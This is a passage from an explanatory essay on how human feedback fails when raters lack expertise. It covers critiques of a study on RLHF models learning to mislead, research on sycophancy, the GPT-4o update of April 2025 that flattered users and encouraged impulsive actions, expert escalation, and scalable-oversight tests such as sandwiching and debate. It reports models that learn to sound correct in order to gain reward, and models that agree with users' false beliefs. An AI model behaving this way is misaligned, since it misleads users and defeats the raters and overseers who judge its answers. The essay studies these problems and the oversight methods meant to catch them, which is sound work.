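In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the experiment had produced much of the effect. The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. The model in training received so little of the passage that 86% to 88% of questions were impossible to answer from it. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could increase its reward mainly by learning to sound correct.

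Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. With the original setup, they too found that reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

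The critics repeated only one of the three setups and used no human evaluators, so they didn't test whether the improved model's remaining errors were harder to spot. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who stand by their claim. The team had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

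A developer training a reading assistant would normally give the reward model the passage, so the original experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary training. But a layperson comparing two answers about lithium is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't seen the passage. The rerun suggests that training on such judgments does little to improve accuracy, even when it doesn't make the model more misleading. The increase to 72% came when the reward model had the information it needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

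### When raters reward agreement

Shapira and colleagues make a more general argument in their study of sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that training makes a behavior more common exactly when answers showing it tend to have higher values of *e*<sup>R/τ</sup>, the factor from the exact solution. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and on balance favor agreement, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward, even with unlimited data. Light training then makes the AI system more sycophantic.

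"On balance" here means the average log-odds of raters' choices, so a few errors that raters reject overwhelmingly can outweigh many that they narrowly prefer. Raters who reject blatant errors 99% of the time can therefore lower a model's overall error rate while rewarding its subtler errors.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement in practice. They added a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer, to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions.

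The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favored agreement, and more truthful on the others. So preference training often corrects false beliefs, but whether it does on a given question depends on what the reward favors.

Some raters may know that a user is wrong but still favor a reply that agrees, because it is kinder. Others may share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this second problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, since they are especially likely to hold the belief behind the question. They haven't tested this. If they are right, feedback from a chatbot's users would be riskier in this respect than feedback from hired raters who judge other people's conversations.

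They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic. Applying the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false. That is easy for trivia with known answers, but for a question about drug interactions, someone who knows pharmacology would have to judge whether the belief is false.

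### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used user ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

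The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results from tests and users, and it launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use, including users' feedback, had shown that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

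Users' missing knowledge only partly explains the sycophancy in GPT-4o. People can enjoy flattery while knowing that it is flattery, so many of the thumbs-up ratings may have accurately reflected what users liked, but they were a poor guide to what would be good for those users later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback." The clearest case of missing knowledge would be one where a user gave a thumbs-up to a reply that confirmed a false belief, or couldn't tell that encouragement to act on an impulse was bad advice. OpenAI doesn't report how many ratings came from such cases.

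People with relevant experience had noticed a problem before the launch, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and users' approval. The decision to launch therefore wasn't a failure of lay knowledge. The warning was vague, though, and some of the people who gave it were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over concerns about a model's behavior even when the metrics are good.

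Ordinary users also helped expose the model's flattery within days, because it was obvious once enough people had used the model. An update that made ChatGPT slightly worse at warning about drug interactions might have earned just as many thumbs-up ratings, and users would have had little reason to complain so quickly.

The account is weak evidence about the size of the effect. OpenAI says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, but it doesn't report results for a version of the update trained without the thumbs ratings. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback went wrong in this episode, but they are more doubtful that standard training on hired raters' comparisons has the same effect.

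### Facts, preferences and authority

Raters may give a response a thumbs-up because they think it is true or because they like it, and a lack of expertise matters much more in the first case. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. They can exercise authority, deciding as representatives of the public how a system should behave. Or they can extend the developers' judgments to cases the developers have no time to consider.

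| Role of the rating | Coyne's example | Suitable raters |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about facts | Is the medication dose correct? | People with expertise in the field |
| Evidence about preferences | Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views |
| Authority | Should a chatbot take a position on who won the 2020 US election? | A random, representative group |
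| Extension | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | People who will judge as the developers would |

Raters' lack of expertise most directly undermines their ratings as evidence about facts. If a thousand people without medical training approve a lithium dose, their approval is little evidence that it is safe. Their views on whether a chatbot's tone is condescending are useful evidence. A representative group could also reasonably decide how cautious a chatbot should be in giving medical advice, but ibuprofen affects lithium levels regardless of what the group decides.

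In practice, the roles overlap more. Someone who prefers the answer recommending ibuprofen wants a safe way to treat a headache and mistakenly thinks the answer offers one. Counting the choice as a preference for ibuprofen would misrepresent what the person wants. Authority has a similar limit, because people who decide how much risk to allow need to know roughly how large the risk is.

Published projects have used raters in different ways. According to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT "to our preferences" and mostly avoided raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne reads this as using raters in the evidence role. If so, the hope was reasonable for harms that most people recognize, but much less reasonable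 for harms that take specialized knowledge to recognize.

Coyne recommends dividing a judgment into parts and asking suitable people to judge each one. For the headache question, pharmacists would judge safety and laypeople would judge clarity and kindness. This would separate polish from correctness, which the worked example combined in a single choice between two answers. The developer would still have to decide how much clarity is worth compared with safety, and Coyne doesn't say how.

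Coyne also suggests that agreement between raters is a suitable check on factual ratings, and that Condorcet's theorem may justify a majority vote. For specialized harms, both points hold only when the raters know the field.

Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give an answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters can be inconsistent because they are careless or indifferent as well as because they lack knowledge, so the figure doesn't show how much expertise would have helped.

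### Giving more weight to better raters

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in comparison data and recommends expert labels and fact-checking. Experts are expensive, though. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models, reports paying them $250 an hour and still having trouble recruiting people who could judge the technical questions. Lay ratings may also be becoming less useful for training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the best human judgments can improve them further.

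A cheaper option is to keep a mixed crowd and estimate which raters to trust. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply a version of Dawid and Skene's method to preference comparisons. They estimate each rater's reliability from patterns of agreement, then give a comparison up to twice as much weight in training when reliable raters agree about it as when they are evenly split. They report better results than with standard methods. The weighting should help against careless raters, but like the original method, it is weak when most raters make the same error. If nearly everyone prefers a polished wrong answer, that comparison gets close to the maximum weight.

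Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate expertise while they train the model. Their method applies to questions with a fixed set of *K* possible answers. Each rater *i* has an expertise value *b*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, and the method assumes that

$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ gives answer } y) = b_i\,P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-b_i}{K}$$

A rater with an expertise of 1 answers as the model predicts, and one with an expertise of 0 guesses at random. The training algorithm adjusts the model and the expertise values together, without access to the correct answers. The lower a rater's estimated expertise, the less their labels influence the model.

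The clearest result with real raters comes from a task in which crowd workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, a mid-sized model reached 92.4% accuracy when trained with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary training. With every available label, REALM reached 93.5%, Dawid and Skene's method 91.6% and majority vote 84.9%. The researchers had deliberately combined the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least, and this wide gap in reliability favored REALM. REALM made almost no difference on a task with trained raters of similar quality.

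Many of the poor raters in that task were probably careless or had misunderstood the instructions, since most people can recognize a personal attack. Simulated raters provide a closer comparison with specialized harms. In one test, three of them answered questions about biomedical research. One was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. When trained on their answers, the largest model reached 58% accuracy with REALM and 44% with ordinary training. It reached 71% when trained on correct answers.

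A similar test used two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. Two of the three raters again picked the wrong option 90% of the time, and about 63% of the labels were wrong. Ordinary training lowered the largest model's accuracy to 26%. With REALM, the model reached 76%, close to the 78% it reached when trained on correct answers. This looks like the ideal result, because one expert prevailed over a misinformed majority.

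The labels alone can't explain it, because they fit better with the two poor raters being reliable and the expert guessing. Probably, the language model had learned some everyday physics in its earlier training and so favored the expert's answers from the start. Another result supports this explanation. When Ghiasvand and colleagues let the expertise values change only slowly, a mid-sized model scored about 40%, worse than chance, because it had learned the majority's answers before the method could discount them. With faster changes, it scored 66%. A developer without known answers to check against would have trouble telling which setting had worked.

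If this explanation is right, the method can identify the pharmacist among the raters when the model's initial predictions already tend to agree with the pharmacist. That may well be true of lithium and ibuprofen, since the warning is in standard references. For a newly discovered interaction, the model's initial predictions might match the lay raters' assumption, and training would then lower the pharmacist's estimated expertise.

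Ghiasvand and colleagues haven't applied REALM to preference comparisons, which may be difficult for it because they have only two options. In the two-option test, the method estimated the good rater's expertise at 0.28 instead of 0.9. It also gives each rater a single expertise value for all questions, so it would not show that a pharmacist is better than other raters only on pharmacology questions. An extended version estimates a separate value for each subject, but someone has to sort the questions by subject first.

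A developer who knows which raters are pharmacists could directly give their ratings more weight. In the worked example, where a tenth of the raters are experts, each expert's choice would have to count a little more than four times as much as a layperson's for training to favor the correct answer. If only 2% were experts, each expert's choice would have to count about 23 times as much, and so would any mistake an expert made.

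## What does escalation to experts fix, and what does it leave?

Escalation means passing a case from lay raters or general moderators to people with specialized knowledge. For example, a developer can keep its lay raters and have pharmacists judge only some of the cases, instead of giving pharmacists' ratings extra weight. This lets a few experts cover far more material than they could read themselves. But experts can't correct mistakes in cases that never reach them, and they disagree widely with each other on some questions.

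### How much a two-stage system catches

An escalation system catches a harmful item only if the first stage sends it to an expert and the expert then recognizes the harm:

$$\text{share of harms caught} = \text{share escalated} \times \text{share of those that experts recognize}$$

Suppose lay raters escalate 60% of harmful items and experts recognize 90% of the harmful items they see. The system then catches 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of harmful items. Even perfect experts would raise this only to 60%, because the other 40% would never reach them.

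These rates are illustrative. The 60% and the 86% specificity used below come from the lay majority's results on endorsing replies, and the 90% is an assumption. The table also shows the results if lay raters escalate only 5% of harmful items, which is probably more realistic for posts like the lithium tips.

| How items reach experts | Harms caught if lay raters escalate 60% | Harms caught if lay raters escalate 5% |
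|---|---|---|
| Lay raters only | 54% | 4.5% |
| Lay raters, plus a random tenth of the rest | 58% | 13% |
| Routing by subject, with 95% sensitivity | 86% | 86% |

A random audit of a tenth of the remaining items adds little when lay raters do fairly well, but it almost triples the number of harmful items caught when they miss nearly everything. Routing by subject sends experts every item about, say, medicines, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. It works best here because most people can tell that a post is about medicines, even if they can't tell that its advice is dangerous.

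Experts also have to read many harmless items. If 100 of 10,000 items are harmful, lay raters with 60% sensitivity and 86% specificity escalate 60 of the harmful items and 1,386 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Experts therefore review about 1,450 items and recognize 54 of the 60 harmful ones. At five minutes per item, this takes about 120 hours, or three weeks of full-time work for one pharmacist.

The random audit adds 855 items for experts to review and catches three or four more harms, or about 240 reviews per harm, compared with 27 for the items that lay raters escalate. The audit is more useful for estimating how many harms lay raters miss. If experts find four harmful items in a random tenth, lay raters probably missed about 40 in all, although with so few cases the true number could be from 10 to 100.

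When items are routed by subject, the experts' workload depends on how common the subject is. If 15% of 10,000 items are about medicines, experts review about 1,500, hardly more than lay raters would send them, and catch far more of the harms. But if all 10,000 are answers from a health chatbot, routing by subject doesn't narrow them down, and the experts would have to read nearly everything.

When a harm is rarer, experts must review more harmless items for each harmful one. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a first stage with 86% specificity would escalate about 1,400 ordinary messages out of every 10,000, along with at most one that showed those signs. Experts also raise false alarms. If they wrongly marked 5% of the 1,386 harmless items above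 as harmful, they would mark 69 harmless items and only 54 harmful ones.

### What should send a case to an expert?

Complaints work well when the person affected knows something that a reviewer can't see, like the girl who never agreed to have her photo published. But people are unlikely to complain about a post if they don't connect it with the harm. A lithium patient who develops a tremor and blames the illness, for example, has no reason to complain about a post on headaches. Complaints also tend to come after someone has followed the advice. Trusted flaggers can complain earlier, but they have to come across the post first.

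A developer could also escalate an answer whenever raters disagree about it or say they aren't sure. Suppose three laypeople judge the lithium post and each has a 5% chance of marking it as harmful. A majority would mark it less than 1% of the time, but at least one would do so 14% of the time. Escalating on a single vote therefore helps a lot, but it still misses the post 86% of the time. If each rater also wrongly marks 3% of harmless posts, experts receive about 9% of those as well.

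This trigger fails when everyone is confidently wrong, as many of Koriat's students were on misleading questions. People who have never heard of the interaction don't feel unsure about the lithium tips, so they don't ask for help.

Routing by subject avoids this problem, but someone has to list the subjects, and a dangerous conversation may not appear to fit any of them. A system that routed questions about psychiatric drugs would miss the woman who asked about her headache without mentioning lithium. If it routed every question about headaches, pharmacists would have an enormous queue and would still need to ask what else she took. She might have mentioned lithium weeks earlier in another conversation. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty with risks of self-harm and violence, where the signs can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

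Routing can also narrow things down too much. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says that it could check more than 200,000 claims on any given day. Its AI tools reduce these to about 30, and a further model estimates which of those could do the most harm. The model considers three things:

- whether the claim would leave people with a false understanding of the facts
- whether enough people would believe it for the harm to occur
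- whether those people could act on it and would want to

This is a sensible way to use a few fact-checkers, but the lithium post might not make the list. Readers would find it believable and easy to act on, but relatively few people take lithium. Software that looks for checkable claims might not find one in the post.

A random audit misses most harmful items, but it doesn't favor harms that are easy to notice, so a platform needs at least a small one even if its other triggers seem to work well. The platform could also audit medical posts more heavily than the rest, as long as it records the sampling rates and adjusts its estimates for them.

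### Reports from people who can't name the cause

Drug regulators already rely on reports from people who often can't tell what made them ill. Britain's Yellow Card scheme accepts reports of suspected side effects from patients as well as health professionals. Patients describe what happened and list what they were taking, and specialists look for causes across many reports.

As an invented example, suppose that 40 reports name both lithium and ibuprofen, and 12 of them mention tremor. Another 2,000 reports name lithium without ibuprofen, and 200 of those mention tremor. Specialists can compare the two shares:

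$$\frac{12/40}{200/2{,}000} = \frac{30\%}{10\%} = 3$$

Tremor is three times as common in the reports that name both lithium and ibuprofen. None of the 12 patients needed to suspect the ibuprofen, as long as they listed it. The specialists would then check whether the tremor began after the patient added ibuprofen, whether anyone had measured lithium levels, and whether a plausible mechanism exists.

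Patients can contribute facts that a doctor may not have. A prescription record won't show that someone bought ibuprofen at a supermarket, and people may never mention a mild tremor. In this system, patients answer questions about things they are well placed to know, while trained people handle the pharmacology.

It can also produce many false alarms. If specialists compare 1,000 pairs of drugs for 50 symptoms each, they make 50,000 comparisons. If one in a thousand looks suspicious by chance, they have 50 false leads to investigate. News coverage can create more false leads. A story about lithium and painkillers may prompt people with a tremor to report it, which raises the ratio even if tremor is no more common than before. The ratio also doesn't measure risk, since nobody knows how many people took both drugs without trouble and had nothing to report.

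A chatbot developer could copy this design. A few days after the chatbot gives advice, the developer could ask some users whether they followed it, what happened, and what other medicines they take, rather than collecting only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The woman with the headache might then report both the ibuprofen and the lithium, and a pharmacist would see the problem immediately. But this method detects a harm only after it has begun, and only if the person can notice it. It would miss a website that stores its passwords badly, because the owner would notice nothing wrong.

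### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The 90% in the arithmetic above assumes a right answer exists for experts to recognize. A pharmacist can look up the right answer for lithium and ibuprofen. The psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* had a less clear-cut task. They scored 360 AI answers to mental health questions on eight qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

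Jafari and colleagues then measured the reliability of the scores. In this measure, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{V_{\text{answers}} + V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{other}}}$$

*V*<sub>answers</sub> is the variation between answers, *V*<sub>raters</sub> is the variation from some raters being stricter than others, and *V*<sub>other</sub> is all remaining variation, including disagreements about particular answers. Researchers often treat values below 0.40 as poor. The table gives results for five of the eight qualities.

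| Quality | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

More psychiatrists would make the average rating more reliable. By the standard formula, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 12 psychiatrists per answer for correctness and more than 30 for boundaries. But this helps only if the average is worth knowing, and the average rating for boundaries may not be.

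"Boundaries" refers to how clearly an answer states an AI system's limits. One psychiatrist gave high scores only to answers that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and scored 92% of the answers at 2. A second psychiatrist thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy, and gave only scores of 3, 4 and 5. If developers had to rewrite answers that scored below 3, the first psychiatrist would send back at least 92% of the answers and the second none, and an average score of 3 would satisfy neither standard.

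Both psychiatrists could see whether an answer contained the reminder, but they disagreed about whether it needed one, so missing knowledge doesn't explain their disagreement. Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would resolve it, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of what AI should do.

The psychiatrists' disagreement was among the widest on answers to people with suicidal thoughts and answers that might reinforce hallucinations. Averaged over the eight qualities, their scores deviated by 0.60 points on both, compared with 0.57 on answers about self-harm and 0.46 on answers about ADHD. The 0.14-point gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and disagree about how directive an AI system should be.

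Some of the low reliability figures may exaggerate the disagreement. The strictest psychiatrist's average scores for severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78, close to the top of the scale. If the answers differ little on some quality, reliability can be low even when raters' scores are close together.

Those two averages are also ambiguous. The paper describes all its scales as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but it interprets high scores for harm as a sign that this psychiatrist saw more danger. If 5 was also the best score for harm, the psychiatrist who was strictest about disclaimers thought the answers were very safe. This ambiguity affects the account of the psychiatrist's clinical philosophy but not the reliability figures.

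Three psychiatrists can't represent their profession. Each scored every answer only once, so the study can't show how often a psychiatrist would have scored the same answer differently a second time. The psychiatrists also noted that they had little information about the patient. They had to imagine who was reading each reply, and the same reply might suit one patient and harm another.

### Why other studies report more agreement

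OpenAI's figures look much better. For its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

Physicians' agreement looks similar on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who decided whether answers met written criteria on matters such as whether to recommend emergency care. Usually two physicians judged each case, and the physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases.

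These percentages can't be compared directly with a reliability of 0.09 to 0.30, because they include agreement by chance. HealthBench physicians said that the criterion was met 77% of the time. Two physicians who answered at random at that rate would agree on

$$0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 65\%$$

of cases. Correcting for this gives a Cohen's kappa of

$$\frac{0.775 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.36$$

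That is still better than the psychiatrists did, but the difference is much smaller than it first appears.

OpenAI doesn't report what share of responses its clinicians considered undesirable, so their 74% agreement can't be corrected for chance in the same way. Kappa would be 0.48 if that share was half and 0.19 if it was a fifth.

A two-way verdict also hides differences that would show on a five-point scale. Clinicians who would score a response 3, 4 and 5 might all call it desirable. But a small difference near the dividing line can also become a complete disagreement. OpenAI also chose difficult conversations in which a model was likely to respond badly, so the responses may have varied more in quality than the 360 answers did. Clear differences in quality are easier to agree on.

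Borgohain and Mariathas also mention a lower range from HealthBench's creators, who put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. Raw agreement was between 70% and 81% in all seven groups of criteria, so the lower range probably comes from a stricter measure. The creators scored their AI grader with a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so disagreements about the rarer verdict count for more.

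The disagreements also seem to have different causes. Each psychiatrist had a consistent standard, but the standards differed. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and most of the variation was specific to the case. Narrow written criteria may leave less room for a physician's general philosophy than a broad scale for empathy or boundaries does.

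Some of the disagreement among physicians in HealthBench looks avoidable. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when nothing was uncertain. The odds were no higher when the medical answer itself was uncertain. This supports asking the woman with the headache what else she takes before consulting a second pharmacist. But asking for missing context would leave most of the disagreement in place, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

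Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree on borderline ones. The evidence is much stronger for the good answers than for the bad ones. Physicians disagreed on only 1.9% of the cases that nearly everyone passed, but on 38.5% of those in the lowest quality group, where most verdicts were "not met." That group probably mixes clearly bad answers with borderline ones, so the 38.5% figure doesn't show how reliably physicians agree that an answer is dangerous.

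Jafari and colleagues recommend treating disagreement between experts as a reason for more caution. If psychiatrists differ over a reply to a suicidal user, the AI system could behave more conservatively or pass the conversation to a person. But it is hard to know which cases to show to more than one expert. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed case and one undisputed one, their best model picked the disputed case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For now, a developer would have to get two opinions on a sample of cases to find out where experts disagree.

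It would then have to decide whose standard to follow. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before rating, so that developers can keep their views separate instead of averaging them. A crisis hotline could give more weight to psychiatrists who put immediate safety first. Choosing a standard is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who can't know whether the next user is in danger or just curious about ways to cope with stress.

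### Crowd notes and fact-checkers at Meta

Outside the United States, Meta still pays professional fact-checkers to review posts that may be false, so a misleading medical post can reach someone who can research it and call a specialist. In March 2026, the Oversight Board published an opinion on Meta's plans to introduce crowd notes in other countries. The Board expressed "serious doubts" that notes could meaningfully address harmful misinformation, because they appear late, are few in number, and depend on reliable outside sources.

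In its March opinion, the Oversight Board made no recommendation about whether Meta should keep its fact-checkers, since Meta hadn't asked. But in September, when Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, the Board urged the company not to consider notes "a direct replacement for factchecking" (*Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries*, 2026).

Meta had told the Board that fact-checking and notes serve different purposes. Fact-checkers assess factual claims, and Meta may show a post to fewer people if they rate it false. Notes can add context to anything, including opinions, and carry no penalty. The Board's co-chairs argue that if the purposes do differ, success with notes is no reason to end fact-checking. This seems right for specialized harms in particular, because a program could publish thousands of good notes on fake photographs without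 showing that it can handle claims about drug interactions.

In *Community Notes PAO*, its formal reply to the March opinion, Meta says that notes are "not a replacement for our content moderation." The company still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and outside experts help it identify such posts. The lithium tips might qualify for removal, but only if someone brought them to the experts' attention.

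Meta's plans for fact-checking are less reassuring. During the Latin American tests, notes stay hidden from users and fact-checking continues unchanged. But once Meta is confident in the notes, it intends to publish them and begin "transitioning" the fact-checking program, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta hopes notes will make the program unnecessary but gave no timeline.

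Meta cites more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes in the United States. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor and argues that the figures are weak evidence of effectiveness. They also don't show how many contributors have any medical knowledge or how many notes were about medicine.

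Keeping the fact-checkers wouldn't guarantee that an expert sees a harmful post, because fact-checkers never get to most of the posts in their queues. Meta's feed of proposed notes ranks them by how recent they are and how many people have viewed the post, with some preference for notes that already have good scores. The ranking doesn't take subject into account, so it can't direct a note on drug interactions to contributors who know pharmacology.

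In its submission to the Board, Full Fact recommended a "fast track system including working with experts" for critical threats. It doesn't explain how this would work. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed three possible versions of a fast lane for certified fact-checkers:

- Meta could publish their notes automatically.
- Meta could give their votes more weight.
- Fact-checkers could check each other's notes.

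Both organizations represent fact-checkers and so have an interest in the outcome, but their proposals can be judged on their merits.

Giving informed raters extra weight would probably do little for a note that most raters misunderstand. In the earlier example, ten informed raters found the pharmacist's note helpful and 90 others did not. For the note to reach X's threshold of 0.40, each informed rating would have to count as much as 43 ordinary ones. With that much weight, the informed raters would practically be deciding the result alone, and letting them do so openly would be simpler and more honest.

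Automatic publication would show the note quickly, but only if its author had the right status. Pharmacists usually aren't certified fact-checkers, and a fact-checker may have no training in pharmacy. Automatic publication would also give up the agreement across political camps that bridging was designed to secure, and people who distrust fact-checkers might start to distrust all notes. Meta could reduce that risk by labeling these notes as expert corrections and using them only for subjects where the facts are settled and a mistake could injure someone. A second expert could check each note before publication, which would catch some errors but add another delay.

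## Can AI assistance let non-experts judge specialized work?

Another way to make up for scarce experts is to give ordinary raters an AI assistant that can answer questions about the field. A rater who showed the lithium post to a current chatbot and asked whether the advice was safe would probably get a warning about ibuprofen. But the rater also needs to notice when the assistant is wrong, which is hard without training.

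### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test of this idea called sandwiching, in which an AI system's ability at a task falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the system to do the task and can question it however they like, but they get no help from experts. Experts then score the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people without clinical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical reference. Clinicians then check whether they succeeded.

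*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiment, which used ordinary chat with a model. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialized knowledge. Another answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. The experiment used an answer key in place of experts.

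| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model did better than either people or the model alone. Some caught errors without knowing the subject by asking about each answer choice separately, restarting the chat in between, and looking for contradictions. This works when a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, but not when it repeats the same false claim every time.

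The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. Average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. The combined vote of the four assisted people reached the highest confidence level, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions. About 16 of those answers were wrong, out of 22 wrong answers in total. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible because they didn't know enough to check them.

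Combining four people's votes added about nine points on the exam questions without the model but less than three with it, perhaps because all four picked up the same errors from it. On the story questions, voting helped more with the model than without it, possibly because participants could check its quotations against the text. With four people and 100 questions in each condition, chance could also explain these differences.

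Participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which methods worked, an important advantage over real overseers. The people working alone couldn't search the web, so the results don't show that a chatbot helps more than a search engine. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each group who had done better alone than the model. This fits the design, which needs people who know less than the model, but makes it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help.

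### Critiques and debates

A developer can have the assistant look for problems instead of leaving raters to question it. One system answers a question, and a second system, or another copy of the first, writes a critique listing what may be wrong with the answer. The rater reads the answer and the critique and gives a verdict, which researchers compare with an expert's verdict or a known answer. Saunders and colleagues (2022) ran an early study of this approach. Bowman and colleagues say their own results echo that study, in that language models helped people with difficult tasks.

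A critique of the lithium post could supply the fact that readers lack. But a critic can find fault with harmless advice too, and the rater then has to decide which objections matter. Developers can train the critic on ratings of its critiques, but this brings back the problem of rewarding whatever convinces people.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend different answers and attack each other's claims over several rounds. A judge reads the exchange and picks an answer, and researchers count how often the judge is right. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If one debater says that ibuprofen is safe with any prescription, the other can point to the warning about ibuprofen in the lithium leaflet.

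Early results from debate were mixed. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), short debates failed to improve judges' accuracy on the same kind of story questions in 2022. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, where debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser arguing for one answer.

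### Recent experiments with human judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 10 scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life. They wrote a true and a false claim for each of 100 subtopics. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Judges chose a claim before and after reading the debate. In a comparison condition called consultancy, one AI adviser argued for an assigned claim, true or false, while the judge asked it questions.

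| What judges had | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, judges' votes combined | 43.1% | 62.5% |

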